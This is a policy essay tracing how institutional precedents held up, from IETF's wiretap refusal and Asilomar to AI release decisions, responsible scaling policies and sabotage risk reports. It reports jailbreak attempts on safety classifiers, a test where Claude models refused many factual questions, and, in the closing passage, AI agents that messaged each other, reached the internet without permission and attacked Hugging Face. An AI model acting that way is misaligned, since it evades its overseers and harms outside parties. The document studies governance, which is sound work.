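The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose participants write the internet's main technical standards, set a precedent by declining to add wiretapping features to its standards. In 1999 engineers designing internet telephony asked whether they should include such features, since many countries require phone companies to provide them. The IETF's leaders put the question to all participants. They recalled an earlier decision about technology that some countries did not allow, and asked, "Is that a precedent for what to do in this case?" They also asked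 whether a refusal would weaken the IETF's control over its own standards.

Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss whether the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) should include wiretapping features in its standards, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands, very few people supported the features, many opposed them and a sizeable group abstained. The IETF's two leading committees, the IAB and IESG, then stated in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), known as RFC 2804, that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards.

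The committees gave practical reasons. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so an international body is the wrong place to satisfy them. A system with a hidden tap is also more complex, and therefore less secure even when nobody is using the tap. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members did not agree. This probably helped the policy last, since an engineer who approves of police wiretaps can still accept that they make a protocol less secure.

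The IETF's decision not to standardize wiretaps took "four months, a grim debate, and thousands of mailing list messages", according to McCullagh's *Thumbs Down on Net Wiretaps* (2000), a report in WIRED. By refusing, the IETF also gave up influence over how companies built wiretaps. Four years later, its leadership was treating the refusal as a precedent. When the equipment maker Cisco published its own wiretap design through the IETF's document series in 2004, the leadership added a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs were not IETF standards.

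In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. In May 2014 the IETF published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, which committed it to designing protocols that make mass surveillance harder and more expensive. RFC 7258 cites RFC 2804 only as an earlier example of this type of statement, and notes that, unlike RFC 2804, it went through the procedure for establishing agreement across the whole IETF. The IETF might have made the same commitment after Snowden's revelations without any precedent, so RFC 2804 deserves at most part of the credit.

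The dispute over TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, was a better test because the people asking for an exception had a respectable reason. Version 1.3 dropped a method that let a company decrypt recorded traffic with one long-lived key. In 2016, representatives of American banks told the working group that they used this method inside their own data centres to catch fraud and trace faults. Two proposals, discussed in 2017 and 2018, would have given them a substitute.

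Opponents invoked RFC 2804, the IETF's policy on wiretapping. Supporters correctly replied that the policy defines wiretapping as happening without any recipient's knowledge, and a bank that decrypts messages sent to its own servers knows it is doing so. The reasons behind the policy gave opponents a stronger argument, because nobody could guarantee that a decryption feature would be used only inside data centres. The working group adopted neither proposal, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without such a feature.

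That autumn, ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant of TLS 1.3 that gave data centres what the banks had wanted. Phone companies had meanwhile built wiretapping systems to comply with national laws. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to China had broken into networks that American companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, much the kind of misuse RFC 2804 had warned about. The IETF's precedent held for 18 years within the IETF, but other organisations continued to develop ways to intercept communications.

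### From anthrax to COVID-19

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a medicine only after long trials. Under an Emergency Use Authorization, it can permit an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it. The FDA must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that there is no adequate approved alternative. Congress gave the FDA this power in its general form in 2004.

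A lawsuit led to the first use. In October 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from requiring troops to take an anthrax vaccine, because the FDA had not properly approved it against inhaled anthrax. In January 2005 the FDA authorised the vaccine for that purpose on condition that troops could refuse it without punishment, and about half of those offered it did. The stakes were modest because the vaccine was decades old and only the military was affected, though nobody designed this as practice for a pandemic.

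During the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, the FDA used its emergency power to authorise a diagnostic test, wider use of two antiviral drugs and certain face masks within days. In October it added peramivir, an unapproved drug for patients in hospital. More than 1,200 patients received it, but without a comparison group doctors could not tell how much it had helped. The FDA did not use the emergency power for the pandemic vaccines, because it approved them through its ordinary procedure for updating flu vaccines. In 2013 Congress changed the law so that the FDA could authorise products before an expected emergency began. Over the next few years the agency used the power to authorise tests for Ebola, Zika and other diseases.

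By 2020 the FDA was therefore well practised at authorising tests. On 4 February, the day of the health secretary's declaration, it authorised the government's own COVID-19 test. But the test was faulty, and many public laboratories could not use it. Hospital laboratories usually develop their own tests without asking the FDA, but during a declared emergency the agency expected them to get authorisation first. It did not relax this policy until 29 February. The routine had worked when one government test was enough, but it delayed the alternatives once that test failed.

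The earlier cases were also poor preparation for political pressure. On 28 March 2020, after President Trump had praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, the FDA authorised it for some COVID-19 patients on weak evidence. It withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after better evidence suggested the drug was unlikely to work. A September poll by the health research organisation KFF found that 62% of Americans worried that political pressure would make the FDA rush to approve a vaccine.

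The agency handled the vaccines better. In October it told manufacturers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, a requirement that the White House had tried to block. Outside advisers debated the first application in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The Pentagon did not require troops to have it until the FDA fully approved it in August 2021. This matches the practice of 2005, though by then the 2004 law had made it a standard condition that people be told they could refuse.

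Officials learned from the earlier emergency authorisations how to issue one quickly, and Congress found reasons to improve the law. They learned little about how much evidence to demand for a treatment the president wants, because the FDA had not faced that situation. The agency learned this between March and October 2020, with hydroxychloroquine as a damaging first case.

### Biologists call a halt

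In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to stop some kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that the new technique could create dangerous microbes. Berg was giving up work that his own laboratory had planned. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes the moratorium as the first voluntary one in molecular biology.

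In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on conditions for resuming most recombinant DNA research. Riskier experiments required stronger physical and biological barriers. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned these recommendations into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its money.

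The guidelines soon came under commercial pressure, when three teams raced to produce human insulin in bacteria. As Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used genetic material that the NIH had not yet certified, and later gave up the results and started again. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed. The company Genentech won the race using synthetic DNA, which let it avoid the strictest rules. The guidelines therefore held among scientists who depended on federal money, even when following them meant losing the race, but gave an advantage to the team that found a way around them. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than Berg had feared.

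*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that self-policing was a small part of what worked in the Asilomar case, which many people cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on recombinant DNA research. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn, under the threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Several other cities held similar debates.

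Critics also object to what the Asilomar meeting left out. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The historian Ben Hurlbut argues that Asilomar gets democracy wrong by letting people who stand to profit from a technology decide which of its dangers count, while everyone else waits to hear from them. Berg answered that the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address.

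Berg may be right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in four days. But Cambridge is evidence that public involvement would not have stopped the research, since the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology after the ordinance. If local people had not had a say, the scientists might well have had guidelines but no permission to use their laboratories.

Attempts to repeat Asilomar have gone less well. Veterans of the meeting and others gathered in 2000 and agreed that the original model no longer fitted, partly because so many biologists now had commercial interests. In 2015 Berg and others met to discuss editing the genes of human embryos and urged restraint. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Colleagues condemned him, which suggests that a norm existed, but formal punishment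 came from a Chinese court, which sent him to prison.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, borrowed this idea in an open letter that asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. No leading lab paused. Unlike most of the people who called for the 1974 pause, most of the 2023 signatories would not have had to stop their own work.

### Advice that lasted three months

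In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether journals should publish them. In December the board, which could only advise, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never made such a recommendation before.

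Publication restrictions had backfired before. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that American journals held back papers on nuclear fission at the start of the Second World War. Soviet physicists noticed the absence, took it as confirmation that atomic weapons were possible, and pressed the Soviet government harder to act.

The board's recommendation was hard to carry out because health officials in countries with bird flu might need the missing details, and nobody had a system for deciding who could see them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including scientists from the two laboratories, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In late March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for the Wisconsin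 paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Dutch one. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result. The Dutch government still required an export licence, which it granted in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

The researchers' pause lasted about a year instead of the planned 60 days. On the day the board reconvened in March 2012, the US government issued a policy for reviewing federally funded research that someone could misuse. Officials wrote the policy during the dispute, though it would have been useful to have it beforehand.

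In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for such projects. In its first years, the review covered only a few projects, because funding agencies decided which ones to refer. A broader policy followed in May 2024. The day before it was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and paused funding again.

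Over 14 years, the dispute produced several pauses and policies but no agreed way to make decisions. Each new group of officials started again from the most recent controversy. No case quite like the journals' has arisen since, so it remains unclear whether the board's first recommendation or its reversal is the precedent.

### Why some of them lasted

Three features might explain the difference: a standing body that deals with the question permanently, a written rule, and regular repetition.

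| Case | Standing body | Written rule | Regular repetition | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF and wiretapping | Yes | Yes, from 2000 | No, only when someone asks | Held inside the IETF |
| ICANN's master key | Yes | Yes | Partly | Worked twice, never in an emergency |
| Emergency Use Authorization | Yes | Yes, a statute | No, but frequent use | Fast, with serious errors early in 2020 |
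| Recombinant DNA | Yes, an NIH committee | Yes, from 1976 | Yes, through project reviews | Held in most laboratories with NIH money |
| H5N1 papers | Yes, but advisory | None on publication in 2011 | No | Reversed within about three months |

All five cases had a standing body, so having one cannot explain much about why their results differed. The biosecurity board, for example, had existed for years when the H5N1 papers arrived. Having a written rule is a better explanation, since the only case without one had the quickest reversal. People can quote a rule to a colleague who wants an exception, as opponents of the TLS proposals did. But the health department's review of risky virus research was also a written rule, and it achieved little while funding agencies could decide which research it covered.

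Institutions seem to need repeated practice to maintain a skill, but much less to keep refusing something. The IETF has kept its policy on wiretapping despite rarely having to reconsider it, because refusing takes little technical skill. ICANN needs far more skill to change its master key. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, its staff use that key about four times a year to sign the temporary keys used day to day. These frequent small tasks probably did more to keep the staff competent during the eight years between key changes than their memory of the 2018 change did.

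Control may explain more than any of the three. The IETF decides what goes into its own standards, ICANN holds the key, the FDA can keep a product off the market and the NIH can withhold funding. The biosecurity board had nothing to withhold, and reviewers and colleagues had already read the papers by the time it gave its advice. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that governing physical assets is far easier than governing information, and that shared norms matter for both. The IETF is a partial exception because its refusal held even though it had no physical asset to control, but only for people who wanted its approval.

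The pressure on these institutions also differed greatly. Nobody opposed ICANN's change, or Netflix's tests on its own servers, so their success is weak evidence that an institution can resist someone powerful. The insulin race and the FDA's vaccine decision are better evidence. In both, the institution could withhold something valuable from the people pressing it, and it had set its conditions before it knew who would fail to meet them.

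A frontier lab has this control over a model that runs only on its own servers. It has less over a model that cloud companies resell, and none over published weights, which is one reason publication norms in AI are hard to enforce. Even with full control, the lab differs from the NIH and the FDA because it would be withholding money from itself.

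## Did early AI release decisions create norms that lasted?

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab, announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. It wanted to prevent misuse and to give the field an example to learn from. This is the clearest early case in AI of a decision made partly as practice for later ones. Other developers have had seven years since then to follow or ignore OpenAI's example.

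### An announced experiment

Researchers at the time usually published their language models in full. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, and OpenAI withheld it for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. OpenAI called this "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build the same model, so it hoped only to gain time for a discussion of publication norms, or what researchers should publish and when.

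Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a longer-term reason in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that people who built far more powerful AI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create some because AI had none.

In May the lab adopted a staged release, in which it would publish the model in steps and study how people used each size before publishing the next.

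| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | How credible readers found its text |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 out of 10 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 out of 10 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 out of 10 |

Cornell University, one of four research partners that studied GPT-2 for OpenAI, scored how convincing the model's text was. The full model scored barely higher than the next-largest version, which made OpenAI more willing to publish it.

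OpenAI had been more worried in its six-month review. It reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Software for detecting the model's text was not accurate enough to use alone.

Actual misuse was much harder to find. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that OpenAI had monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. They also acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

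By November other developers had published larger models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer protected anyone. OpenAI still completed the planned stages to provide "a test case of a full staged release process", so the last stage served almost entirely as practice.

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. The digital rights group EFF objected that a unilateral decision endangered the field's norm of open publication. Others called it a publicity stunt, and the announcement did make OpenAI better known. But OpenAI also spent nine months negotiating legal agreements and studying misuse, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only attention. Because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, it gave up no revenue, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would have withheld a profitable model.

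### A student changes his mind

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model. He spent about 200 hours and at least 600 euros, and used computing power that Google gave researchers for free. According to his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the training took around a week. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish the copy on 1 July and invited anyone who disagreed to change his mind.

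Clark and two colleagues talked to Leahy for an hour without convincing him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, then persuaded him with an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. In an essay called "The Hacker Learns to Trust", Leahy explained that his real concern was a later model that could do serious harm, and that researchers had to agree on safety norms before anyone built it. He wanted researchers to be able to delay a release without being ridiculed, even if their fears turned out to be wrong.

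Leahy still stood by most of his arguments for publishing, so he came close to following a precedent in Schauer's sense, which means deferring to a decision one thinks is mistaken. But his copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already published, so holding it back protected nobody and he gave up little.

In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been master's students at Brown University, published their own copy of GPT-2. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students with no experience of language modelling could build one, many other people could too. They also thought defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

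OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If six groups each had a 90% chance of holding back and decided independently, the chance that all six would hold back would be only about 53%. Withholding a model that others can copy requires near-perfect agreement, because a single release defeats the purpose.

The announcement may even have encouraged the copying. In a 2024 retrospective in *Import AI 375*, Clark suspected that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the lab wrong. His examples include the models Grover, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and CTRL, from Salesforce. In 2019 OpenAI had cited the same two models as signs that caution was spreading, since the Grover team released theirs in stages and Salesforce published an analysis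 of the risks. Both accounts could be right, because the controversy may have prompted researchers to build such models and also to release them more carefully.

### From publishing models to selling access

OpenAI took the question of publication norms to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups. In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations. It said that researchers should discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, that research managers should review those harms early and praise staff who identify them, and that conferences should review risky papers separately. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had already begun requiring authors to discuss the social impact of their work.

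These recommendations mostly concerned academic papers, while the largest models were becoming commercial products. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, only through an interface. Approved customers sent text over the internet and received the model's replies, while the weights stayed on servers OpenAI controlled. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for its research, that few customers could afford to run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. Safety and revenue both favoured the interface, so this decision doesn't show which mattered more.

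When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods from its technical report, citing both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications". Secrecy about methods became normal at the leading companies, but a company with no interest in safety would also have had good reason to adopt it.

Leahy's later career also shows why one act of restraint should not be treated as a commitment. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built models similar to GPT-3 and published their weights. He argued that safety researchers outside large companies needed models to study, and that the companies already had stronger ones. His reasons were consistent with concern about safety, but this time they led him to release models rather than withhold them.

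### Weights that nobody could recall

Staged release by size or by user works only if the developer keeps control of the weights until the last stage. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

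In February 2023, Meta shared LLaMA, a family of language models, only with researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. That July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 itself and allowed most businesses to use them, rather than guarding its next models more closely.

In a 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company that sold access. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

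In August 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had delayed them for further safety tests because, as Altman pointed out, nobody can take back published weights. It also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. The practice of studying misuse before publication had lasted, even though OpenAI had withheld the weights of its main models for years.

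Companies in China, Europe and the United States were still publishing the weights of powerful models in 2026, so developers have never shared a norm against it. Restricting a dangerous model helps only until someone publishes an equally capable one.

### Nine weeks with Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any computer running it. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, reported in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks and Anthropic's previous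 model produced two.

Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, and promised up to $100 million in free use. In the following months, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it estimated contained 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity.

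Anthropic also said it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had better safeguards. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less dangerous model, and the restriction gave it time to do so.

Access to Mythos Preview grew to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers redirect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Approved security organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

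Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works against all of them. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models for part of June, but the company continued to restrict access afterwards. In October it replaced Glasswing with a programme that gives security professionals one of three levels of access.

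Anthropic went from withholding a model to selling one like it in only nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had originally considered existing safeguards insufficient. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. The test results support her, but Anthropic also had a strong reason to start earning money from its best model because it was preparing to sell shares.

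In the last stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI permanently gave everyone access to the weights. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5, so it can tighten the safeguards or cut off a user at any time. That control made a fast release less risky than it would have been in 2019, as long as nobody steals the weights.

### Did 2019 shape 2026?

Three of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. Commentators immediately compared Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* described Mythos Preview as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release a company had delayed for fear of disrupting society. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the newsletter The Batch,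 called the approach "right out of OpenAI's early playbook".

Shared staff make it plausible that GPT-2's release influenced Anthropic, but the company's announcements of Project Glasswing and Fable 5 don't mention GPT-2. They justify the restrictions by citing what the new models can do.

Clark's largely self-critical retrospective is better evidence of what the people involved had learned. He wrote that the misuses OpenAI predicted did happen, but mostly years later and with much better models. He thought the lab should have done more experiments to support its warnings, because "strong claims demand strong evidence". He also doubted that anyone could have controlled the technology for long, since the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from roughly $50,000 to $250 in five years.

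Anthropic's 2026 announcement included the evidence that OpenAI's had lacked. It described flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, and for many of the others it published a cryptographic hash that would let it prove later that it had known the details. Clark's experience may have encouraged this approach, but security researchers had long reported flaws privately and waited for fixes before publishing them. Project Glasswing is closer to that practice than to the release of GPT-2. OpenAI had also cited cybersecurity as a model in 2019, so the two decisions may be alike partly because both borrowed from that field.

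Profit is a simpler explanation for much of the rest. Companies that sell access to their models have usually kept their best models' weights secret, whereas Meta, which did not sell access, published its models' weights. Anthropic would probably have kept the weights of Mythos Preview secret even if GPT-2 had never existed.

But the profit from selling access cannot explain why Anthropic turned customers away for nine weeks. Publicity or a shortage of computing power might explain it. In June, Anthropic limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 because it was unsure it could meet demand. The danger was also more credible than in 2019. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who could not use Mythos Preview himself, called the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

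OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that the danger mattered more than the precedent. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing to restrict a similar model through its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it had not invented in response to Mythos Preview. Two rivals with similar models arrived at similar restrictions, as one would expect if both were responding to the same risk. The GPT-2 episode probably gave them experienced staff and a familiar method, but they would most likely have restricted these models without it.

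### The parts that spread

The Decoder argues that after 2019 the industry rejected gradual release and chose to make models safer before releasing them. That is right about releasing smaller versions of a model before larger ones, which hardly any leading developer now does, but the practice of limiting release to certain groups of users survived. In 2022 OpenAI admitted people to its image generator DALL·E 2 from a waiting list for several months, and in 2024 it limited a voice-copying tool to a few partners.

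It also became common for the leading labs to test for misuse before release, publish a report on the risks and give selected outsiders early access. These practices spread partly because they suit companies that sell access to their models. Customers prefer a tested product, and early users find faults before the public does.

The parts that require a company to give up control or revenue fared worse. OpenAI had wanted to give society time to adapt, and Solaiman wrote in 2023 that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Companies rarely delay a finished model for that long. After being largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in copying the model, the GPT-2 team also recommended that labs talk to one another before releasing models, but labs did not develop a routine for coordinating release dates.

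Companies also kept control over who gets early access. Researchers at Stanford University proposed a neutral "staged release board" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), so that outside auditors would not have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic consulted the US government about widening access to its Mythos models, but it organised Project Glasswing itself. Four of the eleven launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so.

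## What happened when AI companies rehearsed their own safety rules?

A responsible scaling policy is a set of published rules linking what a company's models can do to the safeguards the company must have. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and most other frontier labs later wrote similar policies. Many of the rules covered models far more capable than any that existed at the time, so the labs had a few years to try out those rules before they had to follow them.

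### Stricter safeguards before anyone proved the need

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. Its policy required these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It added filters to block requests for help with such weapons, and more than 100 security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. Acting early simplified the release and let staff learn from using the safeguards.

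This was a practice decision, and the precedent lasted inside Anthropic. Nine months later, according to the company's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day as Opus 4, was still under the lighter safeguards, but every more capable model had the stricter ones. In July 2025 OpenAI also applied its stricter biology safeguards to a new product, ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that it needed them. But OpenAI was following its own framework, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it was copying Anthropic.

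Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also made its security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model weights.

### A report written as practice

The policy also required Anthropic, once a model passed a threshold that none had yet reached, to argue in writing that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals of its own. No lab had published a complete argument of this kind. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote one for Opus 4 "as practice" for the future requirement, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They wanted to discover the difficulties early, find gaps in the company's safety work and try out a process for internal and outside review.

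No release depended on the pilot, since Opus 4 had been on sale for five months, so in that respect it was closer to a drill than to a practice decision. Still, Bowman and colleagues report that the pilot led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of how a model might do harm and supported changes to how the company trains models. They chose completeness over speed, which a company in a crisis could not do.

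The outside reviewer was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It read unredacted drafts, asked for unpublished evidence and agreed that the risk was low. It criticised one central claim for being vague about which tasks it covered, and thought some conclusions drawn from that claim might be overconfident. It also recommended that Anthropic do more to track incidents. METR checked what Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged it justified.

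In November 2025 Anthropic went beyond practice and promised a similar report for each model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The first covered Claude Opus 4.6 and came out on 11 February 2026, within a week after that model's release.

METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, was tougher. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low. But METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the report's four main claims. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A lab would not have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

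### More reports, fewer promises

Later in February, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compared it with the earlier rules in a long critique.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Required once a model passed a set threshold | Every three to six months, covering the whole company |
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind | It promises to hold back only while it has a significant lead |
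| Standard for safeguards | Fixed safety levels | A "strong argument" that the danger is low |
| Preparing to pause | Written procedures and exercises | No equivalent promise |

The last row matters most for practice decisions. Version 2 had committed Anthropic to write procedures for pausing training and to run exercises to test its readiness. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz found no replacement for this commitment and worried that the company might be unprepared to pause if it ever wanted to.

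Anthropic loosened its promises mainly because of competition. It argued that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". The regular reports have advantages. They include models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they assess both the danger its models add and the danger if every developer behaved as it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the pilot report, thinks it helps that a risk report cannot block a release, because its writers then have less reason to play down the danger. Version 3 also requires the board and an independent trust to approve the risk report when a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of its rivals.

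Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objects that Anthropic itself judges whether its "strong argument" is strong enough. The fixed levels were useful because they limited what the company could do, or at least forced it to admit that it had not done what it promised.

The competitive argument is reasonable, and it fits the model in which a lab that holds back alone falls behind without removing the danger. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It kept the promise while nothing triggered it, which was poor evidence of what it would do when pausing would put it at a disadvantage.

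Outside reviews have also become slower. METR published its review of the pilot on the same day as the pilot, but its review of the Opus 4.6 report took a month, and its review of the section on automated research in the first company-wide report took more than two months (METR, 2026). METR judged that this section did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic published its next company-wide report in August, and reviews of two sections followed on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's list of publications. As Mowshowitz points out, new models were arriving about every two months, so a review could appear after the next model did.

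### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another kind of outside check by running their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to comply with harmful requests.

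All the models were already public, so neither lab put a launch at risk. The labs did show that rivals could publish unflattering results about each other without a public quarrel, even when their relations were strained. At the end of July, Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking the terms of use and cut off its commercial access to Claude, but said it would still allow safety testing.

METR offered labs a way to be examined without giving a competitor access to their unreleased models. In November 2025 it announced that it would regularly assess whole companies (METR, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This work led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models were released.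 It also sent an employee to Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the company's internal controls. By the time of a serious incident that summer, METR had recently worked with all four companies.

### A small incident that staff misunderstood

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident began weeks before anyone treated it as an emergency. In late May, one team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed an internal service, and the security team opened an incident. It removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading the security response did not know that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

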